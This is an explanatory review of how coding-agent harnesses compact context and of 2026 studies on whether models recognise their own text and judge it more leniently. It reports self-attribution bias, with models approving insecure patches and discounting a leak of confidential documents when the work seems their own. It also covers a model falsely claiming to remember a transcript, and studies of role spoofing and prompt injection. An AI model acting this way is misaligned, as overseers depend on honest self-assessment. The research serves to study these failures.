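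Claude Code replaces the conversation with a structured summary and then re-reads up to five files, according to Anthropic's *context window*. The exact wording comes from people who extracted it from the program. In badlogic's copy, taken from a Reddit post, the request for the summary instructs the model to attend to "the user's explicit requests and your previous actions". According to *Four-Layer Compression*, an unofficial guide to the program, the summary is placed in a user message that begins "This session is being continued from a previous conversation that ran out of context." *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System* gives the same sentence.

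Anthropic addresses the model as the one who did the work when it asks for the summary, but names no author when it returns the summary. The phrase "this session" links the model to the earlier conversation without identifying the model as the author. Depending on the settings, the harness also tells the model to continue without asking the user more questions, and gives it the path to a full transcript where it can look up details the summary left out.

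OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, stores the summary as an assistant message. In the December 2025 version that badlogic read, the harness prompts the model to "Summarize our conversation above", with a warning that nothing else will be available when the conversation continues. The harness marks the reply as a summary, and the resumed agent sees it among its own earlier replies, without a sentence identifying its author. After an automatic compaction, the harness adds the message "Continue if you have next steps".

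| Harness and date of wording | Who the request is for | Grammatical person | Role of the inserted summary | Instruction about its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, local compaction, December 2025 | "Another LLM" | Third: "another language model" | User | Build on the work; avoid duplicating it |
| Claude API, threshold compaction, May 2026 | The same model ("you") | Second, in the request | Assistant, as a special block | None in the published prompt |
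| Navid's do-it-yourself version, current edition | "You (or another instance of yourself)" | Second, in the request | User | None |
| Claude Code, copies from December 2025 and March 2026 | Nobody named | Second in the request; none in the wrapper | User | Continue, in some settings without further questions |
| OpenCode, December 2025 | Nobody named | First person plural: "our conversation" | Assistant, marked as a summary | Continue if there are next steps |

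Some developers probably never chose whether to frame the summary as self-written or externally supplied. *Building an internal agent* describes a harness whose developer took the prompt "that Reddit claims Claude Code uses" because it already existed and seemed good. The harness compacts at 80% of the context window and keeps the old context as a file the agent can search, which may matter more than the pronoun the prompt uses.

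### Summaries encrypted on the provider's servers

The "another language model" wording now applies to only some of Codex's compactions. When Codex runs on another company's model, the harness requests the summary itself and adds the published wrapper. When it runs on a model hosted by OpenAI, OpenAI's servers do the compaction. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026) warns that any summarising prompt the user has set is then ignored.

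The server returns a list of items to replace the old input. One item has encrypted content that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Codex sends this item back with the next request but can't read it. OpenAI calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The method is still in use, and OpenAI's *Compact conversation* now shows it with GPT-6 Astra.

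An outsider therefore can't see whether OpenAI asks for a handoff to another model, whether a label introduces the result, or which message role the result has after the server decrypts it. "Latent understanding" could mean an ordinary summary that has been encrypted, or an internal representation without words, to which grammatical person would not apply. The published Codex prompts are poor evidence of how OpenAI's own models behave after compaction, because those models may no longer receive them.

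Encryption also prevents the most useful kind of experiment, which is changing one sentence of a summary and replaying the run. Chu could do this, but nobody outside OpenAI can do it with an encrypted item. A false line such as "all tests passed" would also be hard to find. Anthropic's compaction block is readable, but Navid notes that developers must send it back unmodified. They can still change the request for the summary, or write their own summariser and label its output however they like.

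Safety testers face this choice too. *Compaction*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, recommends a setting that tries the provider's own method first and falls back on a plain summary written by a model. A tester who needs to know what an OpenAI agent read after compaction would have to select the plain summary instead.

### Training the model on its own summaries

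Developers can also train a model to work with summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, July 2026) builds compaction into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes whatever led to success more likely. The model doing the task writes a summary when its context is nearly full, then resumes from that summary and its last two steps. It can do this up to three times. The reward depends only on whether the model solves the task. Li and colleagues did not score the summaries separately, because a scoring rule might not reflect which details the agent would later need.

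A compacted attempt is a series of segments, some of them work and some of them summaries, and every segment shares the final reward. If the training process treated each segment on its own, an early summary would appear to come right before the result, even if thousands of tokens separated them. Li and colleagues corrected for this. For token *i* in segment *s*,

*Â*ₛ,ᵢ = (*γλ*)ᴺ *A*ₛ,ᵢ,

where *A* is the advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than expected after that token, and *N* is the number of trained tokens in later segments. The settings *γ* and *λ* control how fast credit fades with distance. With *γ* = 1 and *λ* = 0.9999, for example, a summary followed by 5,000 trained tokens would keep about 61% of its credit. Without the correction, the larger of the two trained models fell from 66.4% to 63.0% on a software repair test.

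Li and colleagues trained two open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and the larger GLM-4.5-Air, and tested them on 200 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They also trained versions that had to act on summaries but received no direct training on writing them. All figures below are percentages of tasks solved with compaction on.

| Model and test | Before this training | Trained to act after summaries | Trained to act and to summarise |
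|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 50.5 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 59.8 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 26.2 |

The middle column is the most relevant to inherited notes because it comes closest to isolating practice in using them. On software bugs, that practice accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement in both models. On command-line tasks, it produced almost no improvement, and the gain came only when the model also learned to write better summaries. The models in the middle column also had more practice at the tasks themselves, so their results don't fully separate the two effects.

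Another test changed only the model that wrote the summaries. GLM-4.7-Flash, without the new training, was the agent throughout. It solved 50.5% of the software tasks with its own summaries, 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. If a model benefits from the familiar style of its own summaries, a better summariser can outweigh that benefit. The 1.5-point difference between the agent's own summaries and the weaker Qwen model's amounts to three tasks in 200, which is too few to support a conclusion. The test can't isolate the effect of style or authorship, because the content of the summaries changed along with the writer.

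The wrapper stayed the same throughout and doesn't name the summary's author. It opens with Claude Code's sentence about a session continued from a previous conversation, followed by instructions to treat the recent messages as "the source of truth for the latest state" and to resume directly. Li and colleagues' request for the summary also resembles Claude Code's, but it has "the work already completed" where the older prompt has "your previous actions", and it refers to the reader as "the next model".

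The resumed agent doesn't get the user's original instruction either, except as restated in the summary. Even so, the trained GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.0% of the software tasks without its last two steps, against 66.4% with them. An agent that relies so heavily on a summary can fail when the summary is wrong. In one failure, from a model trained without compaction, the summary described an old database error as current, although a later test had passed. The resumed agent then debugged a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

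### RECAP and the full-history teacher

A task reward is an imprecise signal of a summary's quality, since dozens of later steps also affect the outcome. In RECAP (November 2026), Jiang and colleagues added a more direct signal, reasoning that an agent with a good summary should behave as it would have with the full history.

To measure this, they let the agent continue from the summary and then have the same model score each token of that continuation twice, once given the summary and once given the original history. Call the compacted context *h̃*, the full history *h*, and everything since the compaction *s*. The distortion is the total, over the tokens the agent produces, of

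KL( π(· | *h̃*, *s*) ‖ π(· | *h*, *s*) ),

where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token and KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if they are identical. Summaries that cause less distortion earn more reward.

The actions after the compaction get their own training signal, with the full-history version of the model acting as a teacher. For each token *a*, the signal is

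log [ π(*a* | *h*, *s*) / π(*a* | *h̃*, *s*) ].

Suppose opening session.py in the login repair took a single token. If the model would choose that token with probability 0.8 given the full history but only 0.2 given the summary, the signal is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the choice more likely after such a summary. If the probabilities are reversed, the signal is −1.39 and training makes the choice less likely.

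Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a 32,000-token window and compared RECAP with training on the task reward alone. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research questions over a fixed set of documents, and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The BrowseComp-Plus result is less reliable because it varied between evaluation runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The trained agent also made fewer tool calls on both tests, which could mean that it repeated less of the earlier run's work.

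The full gain required both signals. Rewarding the summaries alone lowered accuracy on the research questions to 56.7%, while training the later actions alone raised it to 60.3%. On the software tasks, each signal alone added about a point or less.

The harness always put the summaries in a user message and labeled them as another agent's work. The model still learned to use them, but Jiang and colleagues did not try a different label, so their results don't show whether this one helped, hindered or had no effect.

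### Could training make the label irrelevant?

Neither Li and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested the label, so any answer is an inference from how the training works.

The label will probably lose its effect on the model during training. The wrapper is identical in every training attempt, whether the summary is excellent or badly wrong, so the model can't use it to tell which summaries to trust. The reward depends on what the agent does with the content. A model that ignored useful summaries because "another agent" wrote them would solve fewer tasks, so training would discourage it from ignoring them.

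RECAP should have a stronger effect in this direction. At the first compaction, the teacher reads the full history, in which the earlier work appears as the model's own actions and no label mentions another agent. The model being trained reads the label. If the label made it more hesitant than the teacher, the difference would count as distortion, and training would reduce it. This effect is weaker at later compactions, because the teacher's history then includes the previous summary and its label.

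But a model that has seen one wrapper thousands of times might learn something narrower, treating that exact wording as a signal to continue and handling the same summary less well under an unfamiliar heading. Training would then have made the model more sensitive to the wrapper, though for reasons unrelated to authorship. This could matter outside the laboratory, since Li and colleagues report that CompactionRL is part of GLM-5.2's training, and GLM-5.2 is a much larger open model.

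Another risk arises if most training summaries are accurate. Following them would usually work, so a model could learn to trust inherited plans in general, including bad ones. Neither method adds false plans to the summaries to discourage this.

A fairly small experiment could tell these possibilities apart. Researchers could test a model before and after compaction training, giving it the same summaries under the training wrapper, under "you wrote this earlier" and under "another agent wrote this". Some of the summaries would contain a wrong plan. If training makes the label irrelevant, the trained model should adopt plans equally often under all three. If the model has only learned to respond to the wrapper's wording, its adoption rate should differ between the wrapper and the other two labels, but not between those two. If training has made it too likely to follow summaries, it should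 adopt the wrong plans more often than it did before training, whatever the label.

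## How a model tells whose text it is reading

After compaction, the model that reads a summary is often the one that wrote it, but it has no memory of doing so and receives the summary as input, like any other text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls self-recognition "amnesic" because a model can attribute a text to itself only from regularities in the text.

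A model could tell who wrote a text from cues such as the message role, the style of the text and any statement about who wrote it. In some harnesses these cues conflict, so it matters which ones the model relies on.

### The role marker

Before a model reads a list of messages, software joins them into one stream of text and puts a role marker before each message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested the effect of this marker separately from writing style. They prepared 150 short, neutral descriptions with no "I" or "you" and no instructions, and put each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. The models had not written these texts, so the test measures whether a model treats an assistant message as its own, regardless of who wrote it.

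For each token, a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Li and colleagues compared the hidden states for the three versions of each text. If *D* is the distance between two versions, their measure is

*R* = *D*(user, system) / ½ [*D*(assistant, user) + *D*(assistant, system)].

A small *R* means that the user and system versions are much closer to each other than to the assistant version. In Qwen3.8-27B, *R* was 0.26 after the first layer, so the assistant version was about four times as far from the other two as they were from each other. Of 25 open models, 13 showed this pattern.

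Only seven of the 13 models with this internal difference could report who wrote the message. When asked, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others. The other six models did not use the difference to answer, and no model without it answered correctly. When Li and colleagues overwrote the part of the hidden state that carried the difference, the models they edited stopped answering that they had written the assistant version.

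A harness rarely asks a model who wrote something, so an indirect test is more informative than asking. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if that message was in the assistant role, and make a guess if it was in the user role. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, responded correctly. MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did not, although both could name the writer when asked.

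Qwen3.8-27B's format marks the model's earlier replies with an empty reasoning block as well as the word "assistant". When Li and colleagues left out this block and turned reasoning off, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. A harness that stores a summary as an assistant message may therefore lose much of the cue if it formats the message slightly differently from a real reply.

### Style against the marker

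Real messages are seldom neutral in style. Users ask questions, tools return data, and models reason in recognisable ways. The marker is therefore hard to study in ordinary conversations, where it nearly always agrees with the style.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, separated them with what they call role probes. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in five different markers: system, user, assistant, tool, and the marker for a model's private reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state, to predict which marker surrounded the passage. The passages were the same under every marker, so the probe could learn only the trace that the marker itself leaves. For a token with hidden state *h*, the probe gives a probability for each role, such as

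Userness = P(user | *h*).

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. With the correct markers in place, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's final replies. When they removed all the markers, the figure for the reasoning fell only to 83%. They then put the whole conversation inside user markers, and the probe still gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and only a 2% probability of being user text.

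In tests on 200 real conversations, four open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B) still gave text in the style of a user a Userness of 76% to 88% when it was inside tool markers. The probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%. Text in a user message that imitated a model's reasoning scored 79% as reasoning, but only 29% after another model reworded it without changing the argument.

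Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent the marker and the matching style as much the same thing, and that style outweighs the marker when the two conflict. This can be reconciled with the result for neutral texts. The two gpt-oss models, which were in both studies, identified an assistant message from its marker when the style was uninformative, and the probes followed style when it was distinctive. Models seem to rely on the marker mostly when the wording doesn't show whose text it is.

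A probe reads a model's internal state but does not show what the model would answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked newer models directly whether a short snippet had come from a tool. In one test, they packed several real messages into a single message, so that the content in the middle suggested a different sender from the true one. In another, they surrounded random web text, which gives no hint of its sender, with imitation role markers typed as ordinary text.

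Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than imitation markers did, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by content but failed on the imitation markers. So the finding that style outweighs the marker does not hold for every model, and a result from one model's harness may not carry over to another's. Edelman and colleagues did not test summaries, but their results suggest a risk for summaries that reproduce old dialogue under headings such as "User:" and "Assistant:", since some models might attribute those lines to the speakers in the headings and overlook that the whole passage is a summary.

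Neither study can answer the narrower question of which model wrote a text, because the probes have only one category for assistant text, which would include another model's replies as well as the reading model's own.

### Statements about the writer

Harness developers can most easily change what a wrapper states about the writer. Ye and colleagues found that such statements also affect the internal representation of a role. They placed the same request in web pages that the model received as tool output, introduced it in 212 different ways, and measured its Userness. Introductions that attributed the request to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness.

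"You wrote this earlier" might move a note towards the model's own text in the same way, but the result concerns statements about the user.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested a case closer to an inherited note. They gave 14 open models conflicting instructions from several sources, including a user message headed "Your saved note from an earlier session". They measured which instruction the model followed, not whom it took to be the writer. When the saved note and a line from the user were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed whichever came first, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before replying. When the two were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% followed the first.

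Order therefore had a large effect on whether the note won. The heading's effect is unknown because Laddha and colleagues used the same heading throughout. A comparison of "your note" with "another agent's note" would need to keep both in the same position, or an effect of position could be mistaken for an effect of authorship.

One experiment compared role and label for a policy from the operator, the company running the agent. The policy appeared either in a real system message or as a labelled line in a user message. On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy took precedence less often when it was in the system message. This held in every configuration, by 6 to 49 percentage points. So a role does not always outweigh a text label. But the system message also contains the tool descriptions, so the policy's position relative to them changed along with its role.

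### Entropy as a sign of self-recognition

A model may respond differently to its own text without reporting anything about it. One way to detect this is to measure how confident its predictions are as it reads. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token *v*. The entropy of those predictions is

*H* = −∑ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*),

in units called nats. If the model is certain of the next token, *H* is 0. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing else is possible, *H* is about 0.69, and with ten equally likely tokens it is about 2.3.

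G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a model's predictions are more confident when it reads its own text. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 questions from itself and four other models, presented as assistant messages, as user messages and without markers. The entropy of its predictions was lowest for its own answers in all three formats, and placing a text in the assistant role lowered it further. The two effects were partly independent, and the gap between Llama's own answers and the other models' was widest in the assistant role. The base version of Llama, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no special response to the Instruct model's answers and only a modest one to the format.

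To rule out the possibility that Llama simply writes predictable prose, G. and Lindsey had five models read one another's answers as well as their own. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were merely easier to predict, the other models should have had their lowest entropy on them too.

The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

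It also depends on training. OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training, so G. and Lindsey could follow the effect as it developed in the 32-billion-parameter version:

- The base model, trained only to predict text, did not distinguish its own writing from that of other models.
- After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, entropy was lower for its own text in assistant messages. In user messages and unmarked text, it was higher for its own text than for other models'.
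- After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, its own text had lower entropy in all three formats.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap, most strongly outside the assistant role.

A model at the second stage would therefore respond to its own note in opposite ways depending on the role of the message that contains it. By the third stage, the model can tell whose text it is reading from the style alone.

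Low entropy does not require anything like the thought "I wrote this". A model's own text contains few words that surprise it, and G. and Lindsey found that surprise affects the next prediction. The surprise of a token is *S* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model had given it. If *H*′ is the entropy after reading the token, they found that approximately

(*H*′ − *H*)/*H* = *a* (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*.

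A token that is more surprising than expected tends to raise entropy, and a less surprising one tends to lower it. The sensitivity *a* was similar with and without chat formatting. The constant *β* was close to zero for plain web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. When G. and Lindsey altered the model's internal representation of surprise, entropy changed in the expected direction, so surprise is at least part of the cause.

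Familiar boilerplate would also lower entropy, whoever wrote it. Comparing entropy across two versions of the same note by different models is therefore better evidence of who wrote it than a single low reading.

### Asking the model directly

When a model reports that someone else wrote part of its reply, it seems to use a different mechanism. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open-ended prompts, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. They began its answer themselves, in this case with "Haggis is", let it continue, and had it report whether the opening was its own. Across the five topics they tested, the model assigned a probability of between 56% and 99% that the opening had been inserted.

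They then replaced the model's stored representation of the question with the one it would have had if the user had asked about haggis. The reported probability fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. The replacement worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. This suggests that the model compares the answer with what the question led it to plan, and does so only when it needs to report. The part of the change that involved surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect.

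Compaction would probably prevent this comparison. A resumed agent reads the summary without the request that produced it or most of the history behind it, so no stored plan for the summary remains. The agent would have to judge who wrote the summary from its style, its role and any statement in the wrapper. This is an inference, since G. and Lindsey used short questions and models much less capable than the best ones, and did not study agents.

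Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on a similar task in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They collected 1,527 harmless choices, such as tea or coffee, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven phrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model did not prefer, let the model continue, and asked whether all of its earlier text was its own.

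When text was inserted into its conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of the reasoning, 35% of the openings to an answer, and 9% of the complete earlier replies as not its own. It never flagged text it had produced in the conversation. Opus 4.5 had also written the insertions, on instruction in a separate call, so flagging them was correct only in the sense that it had not produced them in that conversation.

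The figures are low estimates, because Opus did better with a prompt that allowed reasoning or explained what to look for, and at best it caught 95% of the inserted reasoning. But when the writer was given five examples of Opus's normal answers so that it could imitate Opus more closely, Opus flagged only 6%, 0% and 0% of the insertions.

For inserted reasoning, Opus cited something odd about the structure in 97% of its explanations, typically a visible reasoning marker that it rarely produces for casual questions. For complete earlier replies, it mostly cited the voice or a contradiction with the final answer. Of the three kinds of insertion, a complete reply is the most like an inherited summary, and Opus flagged it least often.

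Models hardly ever mention unprompted that text attributed to them isn't theirs. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant reply per conversation and asked 14 models to continue the conversations. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations, including models that could often identify the replaced reply when asked. A resumed agent that follows a note without comment may therefore still have recognized that it didn't write the note.

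### Why flagging and following come apart

Wang and colleagues measured detection, where the model answers "not me", and resistance, where it returns to its usual preference instead of continuing with the inserted one. Across their tests, the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08).

Both kinds of mismatch were common in Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers inserted the opening of an answer, Opus flagged the text but followed it in 28% of cases, and resisted it without flagging it in 12%. When they inserted a complete earlier reply, Opus flagged it but followed it in 4% of cases, and resisted it without flagging it in 28%.

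In one example, Opus normally preferred a wildflower garden, but the inserted reply chose a manicured lawn. When asked for a final answer, Opus switched to wildflowers but still treated the inserted reply as its own, explaining, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued."

Detection and resistance depend on different cues. To test the effect of style, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the insertions while keeping the same arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by nearly 5 for Opus 4.5 and by almost 23 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but it had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended more on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference, which multiplied Opus's odds of resisting by about 32. For Gemini 3 Flash, preference also drove detection, and style had no measurable effect.

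On more serious questions, about ethics and power-seeking, Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its accuracy at detecting the insertion fell almost to chance. When Opus objected, it blamed the question or its own earlier mistake, and hardly ever an outside writer.

Studies measuring the framing effect cannot tell whether an agent will adopt a plan by asking whether the plan is its own. An agent may also abandon a plan without concluding that someone else wrote it. Wang and colleagues observed only what the models wrote, so their experiments cannot rule out that unreported recognition caused some of the resistance. Findings about a taste in gardens also may not apply to software repair plans, where the agent can check the facts.

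### Claiming success and disowning failure

In longer agent transcripts, models also judge who did the work by how it turned out. Wang and colleagues had six models attempt 50 software repairs, then showed them their own and one another's transcripts. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to identify a transcript as their own if the repair had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it could not have had any such memory.

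Wang and colleagues suggest that the models confuse authorship with credit, or expect successful work to be theirs because it fits their view of their own competence. They tested neither explanation. The second could reflect a reasonable inference from success rates rather than vanity. Suppose a model estimates that it solves 80% of tasks and that other models solve 50%, and it is equally likely to be reading its own work or another's. By those estimates, a success has a 62% chance of being its own (0.8 / 1.3), and a failure has a 29% chance (0.2 / 0.7). The inference is sound if the estimates are right, but misleading if the other models are just as good.

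Not every model shows the bias. Under some prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the transcripts, including most of its own successes. The wording of the question also changed the results considerably. When the prompt explained how insertion works and which signs to look for, Opus 4.6's accuracy on the software transcripts rose from 54% to 86%, where 50% is chance.

The testing software had left stray hidden tags in some of the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing the tags from one set of chats shifted its answers by 24 percentage points.

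Inherited notes usually record how the work went, so the same bias could affect how a model reads them. A model might be more likely to take a note as its own if it ends "all tests pass" than if it ends "the fix failed", even when both carry the same label. An experiment on labels should therefore keep the reported outcome the same across conditions. A separate question is whether a model judges work more leniently because it looks like its own.

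### Which models the tests cover

The preference test covered eight models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. The transcript tests added others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The selection was partly practical, because the preference test needs a provider that lets users write the start of the model's reply.

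Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models. Edelman and colleagues included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but asked whether a passage came from a tool. Li and colleagues tested the role marker on Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using texts that none of the models had written. The June results remain the most direct evidence on whether commercial models can recognise their own wording, though newer models may well do better or rely on other cues.

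### The login note as another model's handoff

Suppose the agent repairing the website wrote the three-line login note itself, and the harness returns it in a user message under the heading "another language model started to solve this problem". Codex's local compaction and the RECAP design both work roughly this way. No experiment described here combined all these cues, so what follows is inference.

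| Cue | In this note | Suggested writer | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message role | User message | Not the reader | Li and colleagues: the marker can decide when the text is neutral |
| Style | The reader's own phrasing | The reader | G. and Lindsey: own text lowers entropy even in a user message |
| Statement | "Another language model" | Another model | Ye and colleagues: statements shift the perceived role |
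| Content | A diagnosis the reader might also reach | The reader, weakly | Wang and colleagues: agreement matters more for following than for flagging |

The model's predictions would probably be somewhat more confident than if a different model had written the note, despite the user role and the heading. The effect should be weaker than it would be in an assistant message. It may also be slight for this note, which is short, impersonal and close to the neutral texts that Li and colleagues used. A summary of several hundred words would contain far more evidence of the writer's style.

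If asked who wrote the note, the model would probably answer "another model", because the heading supplies that answer and the message role is consistent with it. The model's predictions could still reflect the note's familiar style, since stated attribution and prediction entropy appear to use different mechanisms, at least in Llama.

With either result, if the preference tests apply here, whether the agent edits session.py depends largely on whether it finds the diagnosis plausible. It is likely to find a note by the same model plausible, because a model that once mistook the time zone for the cause could easily do so again from the same evidence. The heading might then do little to make the agent check the diagnosis.

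An experiment could separate the effect of style from that of the heading. A different model would reword the note without changing its three claims, and each version would appear under both "you wrote this earlier" and "another model wrote this". If style drives adoption, rewording should change how often the agent makes the edit under either heading. If the heading drives it, changing the heading should change that rate for both versions. The message role, position and unfinished tests would stay the same, and the agent would be asked who wrote the note only after it had acted.

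## Whether models judge work more leniently when it appears to be their own

A model may judge a note more leniently when it appears to be the model's own, even if the model can't tell who actually wrote it. Researchers have tested for this by keeping a piece of work the same, changing its apparent author, and asking a model to rate it, correct it or reconsider an answer. The results depend a good deal on whether the work's position in the conversation or a sentence about the work indicates the apparent author.

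### One patch in three positions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, rate work in three arrangements. In the same-turn arrangement, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply. In the later-turn arrangement, the work appeared in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user message in a new conversation, by default with no author named. They call it self-attribution bias when a model rates the same work more favourably in either of the first two arrangements than in the baseline.

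Two of the main tests used code. In one, the models wrote patches for real software bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. In the other, the researchers planted unsafe requests in code comments disguised as maintainers' notes. They kept only the patches in which the model complied, then asked it to rate the security risk or decide whether to approve the patch. Two more tests covered computer use. One used 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, and the other simulated an email assistant that was under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents. Simpler tests used multiple-choice questions and short texts about ethical dilemmas.

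The bug fixes came with software tests that showed which patches worked, so Khullar and colleagues could measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. They used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one accepts every patch rated above some cut-off, plots the share of good patches accepted against the share of bad ones, and repeats this for every cut-off. The area has a simpler meaning. For one good and one bad patch drawn at random,

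AUROC = P(the good patch gets the higher rating) + ½ P(the ratings are equal).

A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. Suppose three working patches get ratings of 9, 8 and 6, and two broken ones get 7 and 3. Of the six pairs of one working and one broken patch, only the 6 and the 7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding a point to every rating would not change this. Adding a point only to the broken patch rated 7 would tie it with the 8 and lower the AUROC to 0.75.

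GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in the baseline, 0.92 in the later-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement. That means it misjudged about 1 pair in 100 when the patch was presented as fresh text, and about 8 and 11 pairs in 100 when the patch appeared as its own work. As in the invented example, the ratings rose mostly for broken patches. If inherited notes have the same effect, a model would be more lenient toward a mistaken plan than toward a sound one.

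The shifts were sometimes large enough to matter for safety. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared to be its own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 when it appeared to have leaked them itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. The computer-use figures exclude cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action.

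### Position compared with a stated author

When work appears in an earlier assistant message, the model's authorship is only implied. To test an explicit statement, Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a fresh user message and changed only the stated author, naming the model itself, another model, or nobody. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Risk ratings fell much further when the patch appeared in the conversation where the model had written it.

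Position mattered mainly when the model had written the patch itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the same-turn and later-turn arrangements. That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but tests across many pairs of models also found that the bias was strongest when judge and author were the same model and often vanished otherwise. The format of the prompt can't fully explain the bias. A developer who tests a reviewing prompt only on another model's code could miss it.

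One exception was the 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, where ratings also shifted even though the judging models had not generated them. Another was the prepared answers to ethical questions, where seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the text appeared to be theirs. The shifts on these answers ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

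The bias usually occurs only with both the position and the model's own text, which is consistent with G. and Lindsey's entropy results. They found that the entropy gap between Llama's own answers and other models' was widest in assistant messages. The two findings may be connected, but neither study tested whether recognising familiar text causes the leniency.

Khullar and colleagues did not test compaction or long agent runs, so applying their results to inherited notes is partly guesswork. OpenCode's assistant-message summaries are closest to the later-turn arrangement, and the user-message summaries of Codex's local compaction are closer to the baseline. If these comparisons hold, an agent would judge its own login note more leniently in OpenCode than in Codex. But the note only describes the work. The resumed agent sees the code itself as tool output when it opens session.py, and none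 of the three arrangements covers that case.

### How far a label moves a score

A half-point effect is small, but it may be real. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to isolate the label's effect. To remove the influence of writing style, they had ten models each choose story ingredients, 20 at a time, from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

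The researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored about equally when no author was named. They then presented every selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 under the first label and 4.5 under the second, regardless of which model had made the selection. In their statistical model, the label had an effect of 0.43 points and the true author had no detectable effect.

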